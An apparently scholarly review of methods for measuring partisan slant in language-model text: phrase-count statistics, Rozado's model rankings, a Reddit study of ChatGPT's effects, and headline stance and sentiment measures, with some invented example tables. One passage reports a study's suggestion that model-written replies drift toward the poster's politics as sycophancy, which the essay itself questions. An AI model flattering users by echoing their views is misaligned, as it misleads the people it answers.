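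Monroe and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds ratio and divide it by its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. They also add to each party's counts some imaginary uses of every word, in proportion to how common the word is in Senate speech generally. Statisticians call this a prior, and it pulls every word towards no difference between the parties. If a word gets α imaginary uses, all words together get α₀, and the two parties speak n_R and n_D words in total, then

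δ = ln[(r + α) / (n_R + α₀ − r − α)] − ln[(d + α) / (n_D + α₀ − d − α)]

z = δ / √[1/(r + α) + 1/(d + α)]

For the bigram with 300 Republican and 100 Democratic uses, and almost no prior, δ is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The standard error is 0.115, so z is about 9.5. The bigram with 3 uses and 1 use has the same δ but a standard error of 1.15, so its z is only 0.95, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Swapping the parties' counts would change z from 9.5 to −9.5, so the sign shows which party uses the phrase more. A prior that adds 20 imaginary uses for each party, out of 100,000 for all phrases, would lower z from 9.5 to about 9.2.

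This gave a sensible list for the abortion speeches. Republicans spoke of babies, infants and the details of a procedure, while Democrats spoke of women and their right to choose. Monroe and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which sets most differences to exactly zero, on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams. It correctly found almost no partisan differences in them.

Chi-squared and the z-score hardly differ as ways to choose which phrases go on a list. Monroe and colleagues say that a chi-squared cutoff selects nearly the same words as a cutoff on z-scores calculated without an informative prior. The z-score is more useful for reporting which words are the most partisan, and on which side.

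Chance can still mislead a study that adds up small differences over a huge vocabulary. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2016), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, examined 508,352 phrases spoken in Congress between 1873 and 2016. With so many phrases, a great number are spoken mostly by one party through luck alone. Methods that didn't correct for this suggested that the parties' language was no further apart than in the past. After correcting for it, Gentzkow and colleagues found that an observer's chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from one minute of speech had risen from 54% in 1873–75 to 73% in 2007–09. They also repeated the analysis with the party labels shuffled, which is a useful check because any partisanship that remains must be noise.

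### How well the counts work on human text

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested their score on members of Congress, whose politics they already knew. The score had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' ideology, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though the phrases came from the same speeches being scored. From this they estimated that about 63% of the variation in newspapers' scores is noise. The newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings on the website Mondo Times. This was a rough test, because most papers had only a few ratings and the readers were also judging the opinion pages.

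Rozado got a much stronger result with a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. His scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides ratings, which sort outlets into five groups from left to right. Each data point was a year of one outlet's articles, so an outlet could appear up to seven times. An outlet's vocabulary and rating probably change little from year to year, so the evidence is closer to 48 independent cases than to several hundred.

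The method did far worse on television. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, selected 1,000 partisan bigrams from congressional speeches of 2015 and 2016 and trained a statistical model to predict members' ideology from those bigrams. On speeches by members it had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the members' ideology. On 250 segments of television news, each about 800 words long, which three research assistants had rated, the correlation fell to 0.225. On segments that people had labelled for an earlier study, it was 0.119.

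The vocabulary of Congress did not transfer to television, even though Dutta and colleagues kept only phrases that appeared at least 20 times in their transcripts. Partisan television does have a distinctive vocabulary. Another word-choice method they tried, which compares cable news with the less partisan broadcast networks (ABC, CBS and NBC), reached 0.82 on the 224 cable segments in the sample. GPT-4o, a language model they asked to rate whole segments, reached 0.92.

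Similar methods score 0.80 on news outlets and 0.225 on television segments, probably in large part because the outlets provide more text. An outlet's articles for a year contain thousands of partisan phrases, so random errors tend to cancel out, but an 800-word segment may contain only two or three. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with Reddit comments averaging 34 words. Its phrase scores agreed only modestly with seven machine classifiers. Even the 73% that Gentzkow and colleagues report is not very high, since a coin toss would give 50% and their observer knows exactly how often each party uses each phrase.

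Phrase counts are therefore reasonable for comparing large collections of text but bad for judging a single chatbot answer. The validation on news may also not carry over to chatbots, since a language model's policy memo differs from both floor speeches and news articles, and the television result shows how much accuracy can fall when the medium changes. The safest course would be to have people rate the wording of a sample of the model's own texts and check the counts against their ratings.

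### Different topics or different names?

Rozado lists "gun violence" as a Democratic phrase and "southern border" as a Republican one. These phrases refer to different topics, so a writer who uses "southern border" a lot may simply be writing about the border. "Undocumented" and "illegal", by contrast, describe the same immigrants, and a writer on immigration often has to choose between them. A standard phrase count combines evidence about topic with evidence about word choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and justify the method by saying that liberals and conservatives differ in both the topics they discuss and the words they prefer.

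Many of the most partisan phrases in Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2005 list name topics. "Rosa Parks" and "credit card" were Democratic, and "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" were Republican. The list also contains competing names for the same thing, such as "private accounts" and "personal accounts" for a proposed change to Social Security. The Republican consultant Frank Luntz had told candidates never to say "private accounts", because the public liked the idea much better when it was called "personal accounts".

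Gentzkow and Shapiro had to drop the Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from the phrase "African American", which predicts liberal ideology in Congress but in a Black newspaper mostly shows whom the paper is writing about.

Validation against outlet ratings can't distinguish slanted wording from topic choice. If a conservative outlet runs more stories about the border, phrase counts will place it on the right even if every story uses neutral language. Rozado's correlation of 0.80 is good evidence that the counts track an outlet's overall slant, but it does not show how much of that slant comes from wording.

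There is evidence that wording matters apart from the choice of topic. Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics to study why the parties' language had moved so far apart since the early 1990s. They attribute the change more to different language on the same topic than to different choices of topic. However, this finding concerns change over time in Congress, and lists of partisan phrases still include phrases that reflect the choice of topic.

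One solution is to compare wording within a single topic, as Monroe and colleagues did with senators' speeches on abortion or on taxes. Studies of language models can do something similar by giving every model the same prompts, as Rozado did. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not show whether a score below zero reflects liberal wording, because the choice of prompts affects how often each phrase can come up. Answers on the same topic can also differ in emphasis as well as vocabulary, as when an answer on gun policy focuses on "gun violence" rather than gun ownership.

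A list of rival names would separate the two more cleanly. For each thing on the list, the researcher counts how often a text uses the right-coded name and how often the left-coded one, then calculates

right-coded share = right-coded uses / (right-coded uses + left-coded uses)

A text's score is the average of these shares over everything on the list. Each thing has equal weight, so it doesn't matter how often the text mentions it, provided there are enough mentions to give a reliable share. The following invented counts describe two writers who choose each name in the same proportion but differ in what they write about.

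| Phrase | Coded | Writer 1 | Writer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | right | 10 | 10 |
| estate tax | left | 30 | 30 |
| illegal immigrants | right | 10 | 10 |
| undocumented immigrants | left | 30 | 30 |
| southern border | right | 60 | 10 |
| gun violence | left | 10 | 60 |
| **Right-coded share of all phrases** | | **53%** | **20%** |
| **Average right-coded share of rival names** | | **25%** | **25%** |

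An ordinary count of partisan phrases puts Writer 1 slightly to the right and Writer 2 well to the left. Counting only rival names for the same thing shows no difference between the two writers.

In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, a right-coded share of 89%. Democrats said them 35 and 195 times, a share of 15%. Gentzkow and Shapiro also report that the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative Washington Times 1.3 times as often, which gives right-coded shares of about 7% and 43%. The newspapers differ in the expected direction, but both used "estate tax" more often, and the Post used "death tax" proportionally less than Democrats did. "Estate tax" is the tax's legal name, which may explain why both papers favored it and makes the midpoint between the parties a strange definition of neutral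 wording here.

Building such a list takes judgement. The two names in each pair must refer to the same thing, which rules out pairs such as "war on terror" and "war in Iraq". The list also needs to include neutral names. Answer D in the earlier immigration example refers to "immigrants who lack" legal status, which a count of only two names would miss. Quotations need separate treatment, and somebody has to check that "illegal" describes people rather than imports. The standard count takes its phrases from the speeches, so the researcher's own politics has less influence on the choice. Choosing pairs by hand gives up that advantage. A compromise is to choose the pairs by hand but keep only those that are partisan in the congressional data.

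Rival names would also help with a problem Rozado raises about the zero point of his scale. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may simply be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, any ordinary text would score somewhat Democratic. He calls this speculative because there is no agreed sample of everyday language to check it against. Researchers could at least score plain reference texts on the same subjects, such as encyclopedia articles, to see how far from zero they fall.

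### Old lists and American parties

Partisan phrases go out of date quickly. The 2005 list includes "Saddam Hussein", "oil for food scandal" and the names of judges the Senate was then arguing about. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a list from the 2021 Congressional Record, which has "American rescue plan" as a Democratic phrase and "gas prices" and "voter ID laws" as Republican ones. The newer list will also date, since the American Rescue Plan was a single law passed that year.

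An obsolete phrase does little harm, because hardly anyone uses it. A phrase that changes sides is worse, because a list from the wrong year would assign it to the wrong party. Monroe and colleagues followed the word "Iraq" through Senate speeches on defence. It belonged to neither party before the attacks of 11 September 2001, became a Republican word afterwards, and moved towards the Democrats as the war's toll grew. In debates on judicial nominations, "vote" shifted from the Democrats to the Republicans, as Democrats demanded votes on President Clinton's nominees and Republicans demanded them on President Bush's.

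Rozado's list pools 13 years of data, which makes it less sensitive to any one year's news but can cancel out a phrase that changed sides partway through. It also stops in 2022, so it omits partisan phrases coined since then. Rebuilding the list for each new study solves this, but a model's score may then change even though its writing has not. A study that compares older and newer models should score them all with the same list, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second list.

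All of these lists come from the US Congress, and Rozado warns that his results may not apply elsewhere. The method suits the United States unusually well because Congress publishes nearly everything its members say and two parties dominate it, so a single scale from one party to the other makes some sense. In Germany, where Exler and colleagues compared models with five parties, a researcher would need a separate distribution for each party and a way to combine them. Translating the American list would not help, because a phrase like "death tax" is partisan only where politicians have argued over the name.

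## Partisan vocabulary and policy positions measured in the same models

Rozado's 2025 report is unusual because it measures vocabulary and positions in the same models. Rozado tested 20 conversational (instruction-tuned) models, 11 of them open-weight and nine closed, as well as six base models and two models he had trained to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. All 20 conversational models leaned towards Democratic vocabulary and left-leaning policy recommendations. The report doesn't show whether the models with the most Democratic vocabulary also took the most left-wing positions.

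### Four measures

Each model wrote 810 policy recommendations, 30 on each of 27 topics, including energy, immigration, education and housing. Each model also wrote 4,350 commentaries, 15 on each of 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, judges and journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. The prompts for both were neutral. One policy prompt began "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning" and named the topic, and one commentary prompt asked for the most important facts about a senator.

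To measure vocabulary, Rozado counted partisan bigrams in all these texts and compared them with speeches in Congress. To measure positions, he had GPT-4o-mini label each policy text as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. GPT-4o-mini also labelled each commentary as negative, neutral or positive about its subject, and Rozado compared the averages for left-wing and right-wing figures. He also gave every model the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test ten times each.

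| Measure | Conversational models | Base models | LeftwingGPT | RightwingGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases | All closer to Democrats | Slightly closer to Democrats | Much closer to Democrats | Slightly closer to Republicans |
| Policy recommendations | All mostly left-leaning | Mostly left-leaning, but generally less so | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
| Sentiment towards public figures | Warmer towards the left | Slightly warmer towards the left | Warmer towards the left | Warmer towards the right |
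| Questionnaires | Left of centre on average | Near the centre | Left | Right |

Rozado got similar results from two other ways of comparing phrase frequencies, so the direction of the vocabulary result doesn't depend on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A separate study, *IssueBench*, supports the direction of the policy result. On 20 issues, it found that every model it tested was closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

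However, the vocabulary and position scores come largely from different texts. The position score uses only the 810 policy texts, while the vocabulary score also uses the commentaries, which make up 84% of the total. A fair account of a senator's career will mention the issues they work on, often in their own terms. The vocabulary score therefore depends partly on which people are on the list.

### Where the open-weight models ranked

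Rozado combined the four measures into one ranking. He converted each result into a z-score (its distance from the average in standard deviations) and averaged each model's four z-scores. The ranking runs from 1, the least slanted, to 20, the most slanted.

| Type | Models, with rank |
|---|---|
| Open-weight | Gemma 1.1 2B (1), Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (3), Llama 2 7B (4), Zephyr 7B Beta (5), Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (7), Llama 2 13B (9), Llama 2 70B (11), Llama 3 8B (12), Llama 3 70B (14), Gemma 1.1 7B (16), Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B (18) |
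| Closed | Grok Beta (2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (6), Claude 3 Opus (8), GPT-3.5 Turbo (10), Claude 3 Haiku (13), GPT-4 Turbo (15), GPT-4o (17), Gemini 1.5 Pro (19), Gemini 1.5 Flash (20) |

Four of the five least slanted models are open-weight, and the average rank is 9.1 for open-weight models and 12.2 for closed ones. With so few models, this difference could easily be luck. A rank-sum test gives a probability of about 0.25 that random shuffling would produce a gap this large. Even the least slanted models leaned moderately left.

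Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, rank 7th and 18th respectively, although both are versions of Mixtral 8x7B with different later training. In the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families, the larger versions always rank as more slanted. This may be a real effect of size, but small models also tend to write less coherently, which could make their scores noisier and pull them towards the middle.

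Vocabulary counts for only a quarter of the combined score, so the ranking can't show whether Gemma 2B came first because of its words, its positions or both. Rozado warns that a different mix of methods might change the ranking. The questionnaires are a particular worry because Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models.

The ranking is now mainly of historical interest. None of the models is newer than 2024, and the sample includes no Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi model.

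### Base models: centrist answers, mildly left-leaning text

The base models scored near the centre on the questionnaires but leaned slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that they often answered the questionnaires incoherently, and that this noise hid any lean.

*The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) supports this explanation. Rozado gave eleven questionnaires to 24 conversational models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the conversational models. Even the valid replies were hard to interpret. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the automatic labels 93% of the time for conversational models but only 56% of the time for base models. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random answers, which also fell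 near the centre, so a centrist score may show only that a model could not answer the questions meaningfully.

In the 2025 report, Rozado started each prompt to the base models with a few neutral questions and answers to try to get usable replies. He does not say how many this produced.

Noise doesn't explain why the base models' text leaned left, since random errors should pull those scores towards the middle as well. The models may have learned a mild lean from their training data, which would fit Ceron and colleagues' finding that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. But the zero points may also be wrong. Rozado himself suspects that Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English. The policy prompts may cause a similar problem, because they are about how the United States could refine its policies, and a judge may see any list of things for the government to do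 as left-leaning.

The sentiment result doesn't rely on either of these zero points, so it gives some independent support for a real lean. But the left-wing and right-wing figures on the list may differ in how much scandal or criticism an accurate commentary would have to mention.

The same uncertainty affects Rozado's account of later training. Conversational models leaned further left than base models, and he suggests that instruction tuning may amplify a lean already in the base model. He also acknowledges that tuning could be neutral and only make the text coherent enough for the lean to show. The two Mixtral models are some evidence that the choice of later training matters, because both are conversational and incoherent base-model text can't explain the gap between them.

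### Why RightwingGPT barely used Republican phrases

RightwingGPT made right-wing recommendations but used Republican phrases only slightly more often than Democratic ones. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones. Rozado suggests the difference may arise because LeftwingGPT is the more partisan model or because Republicans in Congress use phrases that are rarer in ordinary English.

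The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. In the 2024 paper, Rozado describes training both models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one on about 7.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of left-leaning text and the other on 6.8 million of right-leaning text. The left-leaning text came from magazines such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker and from writers such as Joseph Stiglitz. The right-leaning text came from National Review, The American Conservative and writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton.

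The second explanation is easier to test, using the news articles that Rozado scored to validate his phrase list. If outlets that AllSides rates as centrist also fall on the Democratic side of zero, the zero point is probably too far to the right for ordinary prose.

A simpler explanation, which Rozado doesn't discuss, is that both models started from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already leaned towards Democratic vocabulary. If its score was −0.05 and partisan training moved each model by 0.06 in opposite directions, LeftwingGPT would end at −0.11 and RightwingGPT at +0.01.

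That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations also leaned left, yet RightwingGPT's ended up on the right. RightwingGPT's training data may explain why its positions changed more than its word choice. Some of it consisted of right-leaning answers that Rozado had GPT-3.5 Turbo write, and these probably expressed conservative conclusions in GPT-3.5 Turbo's usual vocabulary. The rest came from essayists, who don't necessarily use the same words as Republicans giving speeches in Congress.

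The prompts may also have pushed the scores towards the Democrats. "Voting rights" is both one of the 27 topics and one of the Democratic phrases, so a model that repeats the name of its topic scores as more Democratic. Prompts about the Second Amendment could have the opposite effect. Rescoring the texts without any phrase that appears in a prompt would show how much this matters.

RightwingGPT shows that a model can argue for one side without fully adopting its vocabulary. But it is a single closed model built for an experiment, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary open-weight models.

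### Shared direction is not correlation

Rozado shows that the conversational models lean left on both vocabulary and positions, and then averages the scores. He doesn't report a model-by-model correlation between the two. The invented example below shows why a shared left lean is weaker evidence of a link than a correlation would be. Negative scores are left-leaning, and the last two columns are alternative results for the same four models.

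| Model | Position | Vocabulary, result 1 | Vocabulary, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Q | −0.4 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| R | −0.6 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| S | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| **Average** | **−0.5** | **−0.05** | **−0.05** |
| **Correlation with position** | | **1** | **−1** |

In both cases, every model leans left in its positions and vocabulary. But the model with the most Democratic vocabulary has the most left-wing positions in result 1 and the most moderate positions in result 2.

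Correlations also don't depend on where the zero point is set. Suppose an unsuitable phrase list had moved every vocabulary score 0.10 towards the Democrats. Correcting this would put all four models on the Republican side and reverse the finding about direction, but the correlations would not change.

A positive correlation could arise for reasons unrelated to politics, because less coherent models may score closer to the middle on everything. LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT could also produce a high correlation by themselves because they sit at opposite ends of both scales, so a researcher should leave them out. To be statistically significant at the usual level, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 with the 20 conversational models and about 0.60 with the eleven open-weight models. The true thresholds are higher because several models belong to the same family and are not independent.

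Another difficulty is that a single LLM, GPT-4o-mini, judged the full text of each recommendation. If it treated "gun violence" as a sign of left-wing politics, word choice would affect the position score, and the two measures would agree more than they should. Rozado does not report comparing these policy labels with human judgements. His 2024 check, which found 93% agreement, tested a different judge on the easier task of matching replies to questionnaire options.

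A low correlation between vocabulary and stated positions would also be ambiguous, because two measures of position can disagree. *The political preferences of LLMs* found that the Nolan Test rated most conversational models as moderate, while the other ten questionnaires generally put them on the left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) measures eight models' closeness to Swiss parties with two instruments, compares each model's scores across the two, and concludes that measured bias depends on the instrument. Rozado's vocabulary measure could not predict positions any better than one position test predicts another.

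Other researchers could settle much of this with existing data, because Rozado has published the prompts, all the models' responses and the automatic labels. They could rebuild the phrase list from the Congressional Record, score only the policy texts, and correlate vocabulary with position across models. Doing this within each topic would be even better, because it would show whether a model that gives more left-leaning advice on housing than other models also uses more Democratic phrases when it writes about housing. People could label a sample of the texts with the partisan phrases replaced by neutral ones, which would keep vocabulary from influencing their judgement.

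The Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank, first published Rozado's report in January 2025. The institute's mission, as stated in the report, includes advancing economic opportunity and individual liberty. Readers may reasonably wonder whether the institute's politics influenced the choice of topics or measures, and because the data are open, they can check the texts themselves.

### ChatGPT and partisan phrases on Reddit

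Wang and colleagues, whose study first appeared in January 2026, used phrase counts to look for political effects of ChatGPT in people's writing. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors in Reddit's largest political forum and looked at whether discussion changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a closed system, on 30 November 2022. They did not test any open-weight model's politics.

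They compared the three months before that date with the three months after it, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. This difference-in-differences design is meant to remove seasonal patterns. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) using phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record, and labelled commenters as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning based on their average score between June and December 2021.

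Compared with the previous year, liberal-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0030 to the left and conservative-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0026 to the right. Both shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call this a substantial rise in ideological polarisation, equivalent to moving a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. However, at least half of all comments scored zero, so even a tiny change can move a comment past many others.

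The estimates also have a more serious problem, which appears when each year's change is shown separately. A plus sign means a move to the right. "Less active" authors are those outside the top 10% by number of comments.

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
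| All conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Less active liberal-leaning | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Less active conservative-leaning | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Very little changed when ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the estimated effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is relative to this baseline, not an absolute divergence.

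The movement in 2021 is probably at least partly a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Wang and colleagues labelled commenters using comments from June to December 2021, which include all the comments in the "before" period of the comparison year. If someone who rarely posts happened to write "gun violence" in October 2021, that comment would help label them as liberal and also make the "before" period look liberal. Their later comments would probably score closer to zero, even if their politics had not changed.

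It should be strongest among people who post rarely, because each comment has more influence on their label, and the estimated effect is about four times as large for less active authors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, noting that these authors' comments also became longer and more predictable than in the previous year. When they moved the supposed release date back by six months or a year, both groups moved towards the centre. They take this as evidence against an existing trend towards polarisation, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Labelling authors only from comments posted before September 2021 would be a fairer test.

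The finding about emotional tone is less vulnerable to this problem. Wang and colleagues measured hostility by how close a comment's language was to the word "hate". Hostility fell by 0.0039 among liberal-leaning authors and 0.0043 among conservative-leaning ones. It barely changed in the comparison year, so hostility did fall after ChatGPT's release, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations. Toxicity, which covers insults and threats, fell by about 0.002 in both groups, with weaker statistical support. Anger, fear, sadness and surprise barely changed.

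Wang and colleagues also found that replies likely to involve a language model moved towards the political side of the post they answered. They suggest this is sycophancy. But they identified these replies with an automatic detector that gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human-written, even though three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT existed. Phrase counts also can't show whether a reply agrees with a post or only repeats its terms, since a reply that disputes a post about "illegal immigrants" may well use that phrase.

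The phrase score's weak agreement with the seven machine classifiers is more directly relevant to the link between wording and slant. The strongest correlation was only about 0.03, though the comments are very short and the classifiers may label them inaccurately. Repeating the comparison on the policy recommendations in Rozado's archive would be a better test, because each recommendation answers a political question and already has a position label.

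## News headlines and summaries written by models

A headline has room for about ten words, so its writer must decide what the story is and what to call the people in it. *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured position, emphasis and tone in the same headlines. The eleven models tested, all open-weight, produced headlines that favored one side on most issues, and on same-sex marriage the tone of the headlines matched the side they favored. However, the measures overlap so much that some agreement was almost guaranteed. Later studies examined summaries and full articles, and found that a model's stated preferences poorly predict what it writes.

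### Scoring a headline's position

The eleven instruction-tuned models, all from 2023, are two sizes each of Llama 2, Vicuna, Yi and Falcon, plus Solar, Mistral 7B and the Arabic-English model Jais. Each wrote 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics, for a total of 154,000. Ten topics were issues such as immigration, gun control and drug prices, and four were events, including the Hong Kong protests and the war in Ukraine. Bang and colleagues did not score positions on the events, because people take too many different positions on them.

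The prompt asked for ten news headlines about the topic and gave no hint of a side. To find out which side the headlines favoured, the researchers had each model write two more sets, one for and one against, by asking for "Pro same-sex marriage" headlines and then "Anti same-sex marriage" ones. They converted everything into embeddings and looked up, for each ordinary headline, the most similar headline in each set. If S₊ is the average similarity to the nearest supporting headline and S₋ the average similarity to the nearest opposing one, the strength of the model's stance is

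100 × |S₊ − S₋|

and the higher average shows which side the model is on. If the difference is not statistically significant (at p = 0.01), the model counts as neutral. The headlines and similarities below are invented.

| Ordinary headline | Similarity to nearest headline for | Similarity to nearest headline against |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage now legal in every state | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Couples hold first weddings after ruling | 0.80 | 0.50 |
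| Lawmakers debate marriage bill | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.57** |

This model would score 23 in favour of same-sex marriage, although none of its headlines recommends anything.

### Sides on ten issues

Only 12 of the 110 pairs of model and issue (10.9%) were classed as neutral. This overstates how opinionated the models are, because with 1,000 headlines even a tiny difference is statistically significant. If the gap between the two similarities varied from headline to headline with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average gap of 0.8 points would be enough to count as a stance. On reproductive rights, five models were classed as in favour, five as against and one as neutral, but the average score was only 3.07, so the two sides were not far apart.

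Other stances were much stronger, such as support for same-sex marriage, on which Llama 2 13B scored 23 and Falcon 40B 19. As a group, the models were also closer to the supporting side on gun control, public education and healthcare reform, which Bang and colleagues read as a liberal lean. Individual models were less consistent. Falcon 40B was conservative on reproductive rights and immigration, while Llama 2 13B supported reproductive rights (7.4) but opposed immigration (14).

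Output from the two Llama 2 models leaned in opposite directions on three of the ten issues. On same-sex marriage, output from both was favourable, but the 13B model scored 23 and the 7B model 3.3. Bang and colleagues connect this gap with headlines about legalisation, which made up 32% of the larger model's output on the topic and 15% of the smaller one's.

The gap may also come from the headlines used for comparison, because each model wrote its own. Suppose two models write identical ordinary headlines. When asked for the case against same-sex marriage, one writes furious headlines about the collapse of the family, and the other writes mild ones about court cases and bills. The ordinary headlines will look less like the furious set, so the model that wrote the furious set will get a higher score for supporting same-sex marriage.

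Bang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's two sets of headlines may not be equally extreme. They used each model's own headlines because these reflect what it knows about a topic. Scoring all eleven models against one shared set as well would show how much of the sevenfold gap is real. The four sample headlines they print from each Llama model look about equally favourable. The smaller model's include "Religious Leaders Speak Out in Favor of Same-Sex Marriage".

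The labels in the prompts also fail to capture some positions. For gun control, the researchers asked for "Anti-gun" and "Pro-gun" headlines, but many gun owners want background checks. For climate change, the labels were "advocate" and "denier", and neither fits someone who accepts the science but opposes a carbon tax.

### Same side, different stories

To measure emphasis, Bang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 assign each headline to one or more of 15 frames, including economics, morality, fairness and equality, security and defence, public opinion, cultural identity and a catch-all "other". The list comes from the political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues and works for any policy issue. Four models compared on same-sex marriage used a similar mix of frames, differing most in how often they wrote about fairness and equality.

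The models differed more clearly in which people, places and organisations they mentioned. The researchers used a program to pick out these names and compared each model's counts with the average for all eleven. Models that agreed on an issue could still give readers quite different accounts of it. Llama 2 7B and Yi 34B both came out in favour of same-sex marriage, but Llama 2 7B mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as average. Yi 34B mentioned the court, Australia and the United States far less often and wrote more general headlines, such as "The Evolution of Same-Sex Marriage Laws".

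Some of these choices matched a model's position. Mistral, Solar and Yi 6B all opposed the death penalty and often mentioned Pope Francis, usually in headlines where he called for its abolition. But a mention alone doesn't show a slant. The Supreme Court appears in good and bad news for both American parties, so a count of its mentions is hard to interpret without reading the headlines.

Jais had the most unusual emphasis, with subjects related to the United Arab Emirates prominent in 64% of the topics. Its headlines on same-sex marriage included "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage, becoming first Gulf state to do so", which is false. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for invented events, so this headline would count as support for same-sex marriage.

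### Tone towards people and groups

The study's main measure of style is target sentiment, which is how favourable a sentence is towards a particular person, group or thing it mentions. In "Mayor's bold plan rescues failing schools", the sentiment is positive towards the mayor and negative towards the schools, and a single score for the whole sentence would hide that difference. Bang and colleagues used a classifier trained on political news to label each mention of a frequently named target as positive, negative or neutral.

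The paper looks most closely at Jais, Llama 2 13B and Yi 34B on same-sex marriage, which all three favoured. Their headlines were generally positive about same-sex couples, LGBTQ people and the movement for same-sex marriage, and negative about bans on it, so their tone matched their position. But this comparison covers only one issue and three models, and the paper gives no overall figure for how often tone and position agree.

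An appendix reports another measure of style, with different results. A classifier trained on sentences that experts had checked for bias flagged headlines with biased wording. It flagged headlines on same-sex marriage least often and those on climate change most often, followed by those on the death penalty. For Jais, the share of headlines flagged ranged from 0.5% on same-sex marriage to 18.8% on the death penalty.

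Llama 2 13B and Solar showed especially strong support on same-sex marriage and climate change, yet these two issues are at opposite ends of the ranking for biased wording. A strong position evidently doesn't require biased wording. Comparing models instead of topics gives a little evidence in the other direction, since Yi 6B had both a weaker average stance than Yi 34B and a lower rate of biased wording (1.9% against 3.8%). This is only one pair of models, however, and the classifier doesn't record which side the biased wording favours. A correlation between the two measures across all eleven models would be more informative, but Bang and colleagues do not report one.

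### Why tone and position were likely to agree

Bang and colleagues describe a model as choosing what to say and how to say it before writing the headline. Their measures can't separate those choices because both measures work from the finished words. The embeddings compare sentences mainly by meaning, but vocabulary can still affect them, as it can affect the neutral points of Amayuelas and colleagues. "State protects the unborn" and "State bans abortion" could report the same law, but the first will probably be closer to a set of anti-abortion headlines. A model with partisan vocabulary but no consistent position could therefore appear to have one.

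The paper's measures of position and tone can overlap closely. The headline "Same-Sex Couples Finally Able to Marry After Long Battle for Equality" is one of the deliberately supportive examples that define the supporting side, and it also appears among Llama 2 13B's ordinary headlines as an example of positive sentiment. Because the same words count toward both position and tone, agreement between the two is unsurprising.

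A headline can also look slanted because of the event it reports. "Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Same-Sex Marriage" plainly reports the court's 2015 decision, but it closely resembles what a supporter would write. The sentiment measure has the same weakness, since a report that a court struck down a ban may well score as negative toward the ban. If most of the news about an issue favored one side, a model that reported it faithfully would appear to take that side.

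This could explain some of the less expected results. Donald Trump was among the ten most mentioned names on immigration for nearly all the models, and headlines about his restrictions would count as opposition to immigration. The even split on reproductive rights might partly reflect how many headlines each model wrote about new abortion laws compared with protests against them.

Target sentiment also doesn't measure lexical bias in the sense of a choice between rival terms. A count of partisan phrases would flag "Governor signs death tax repeal" because "death tax" is a Republican phrase, but target sentiment would not, because the headline is neutral about the governor. The reverse is true of "Heroic governor defends estate tax", which praises the governor and uses the tax's legal name. Bang and colleagues call their measure "lexical polarity", which makes it sound more like a measure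 of word choice than it is.

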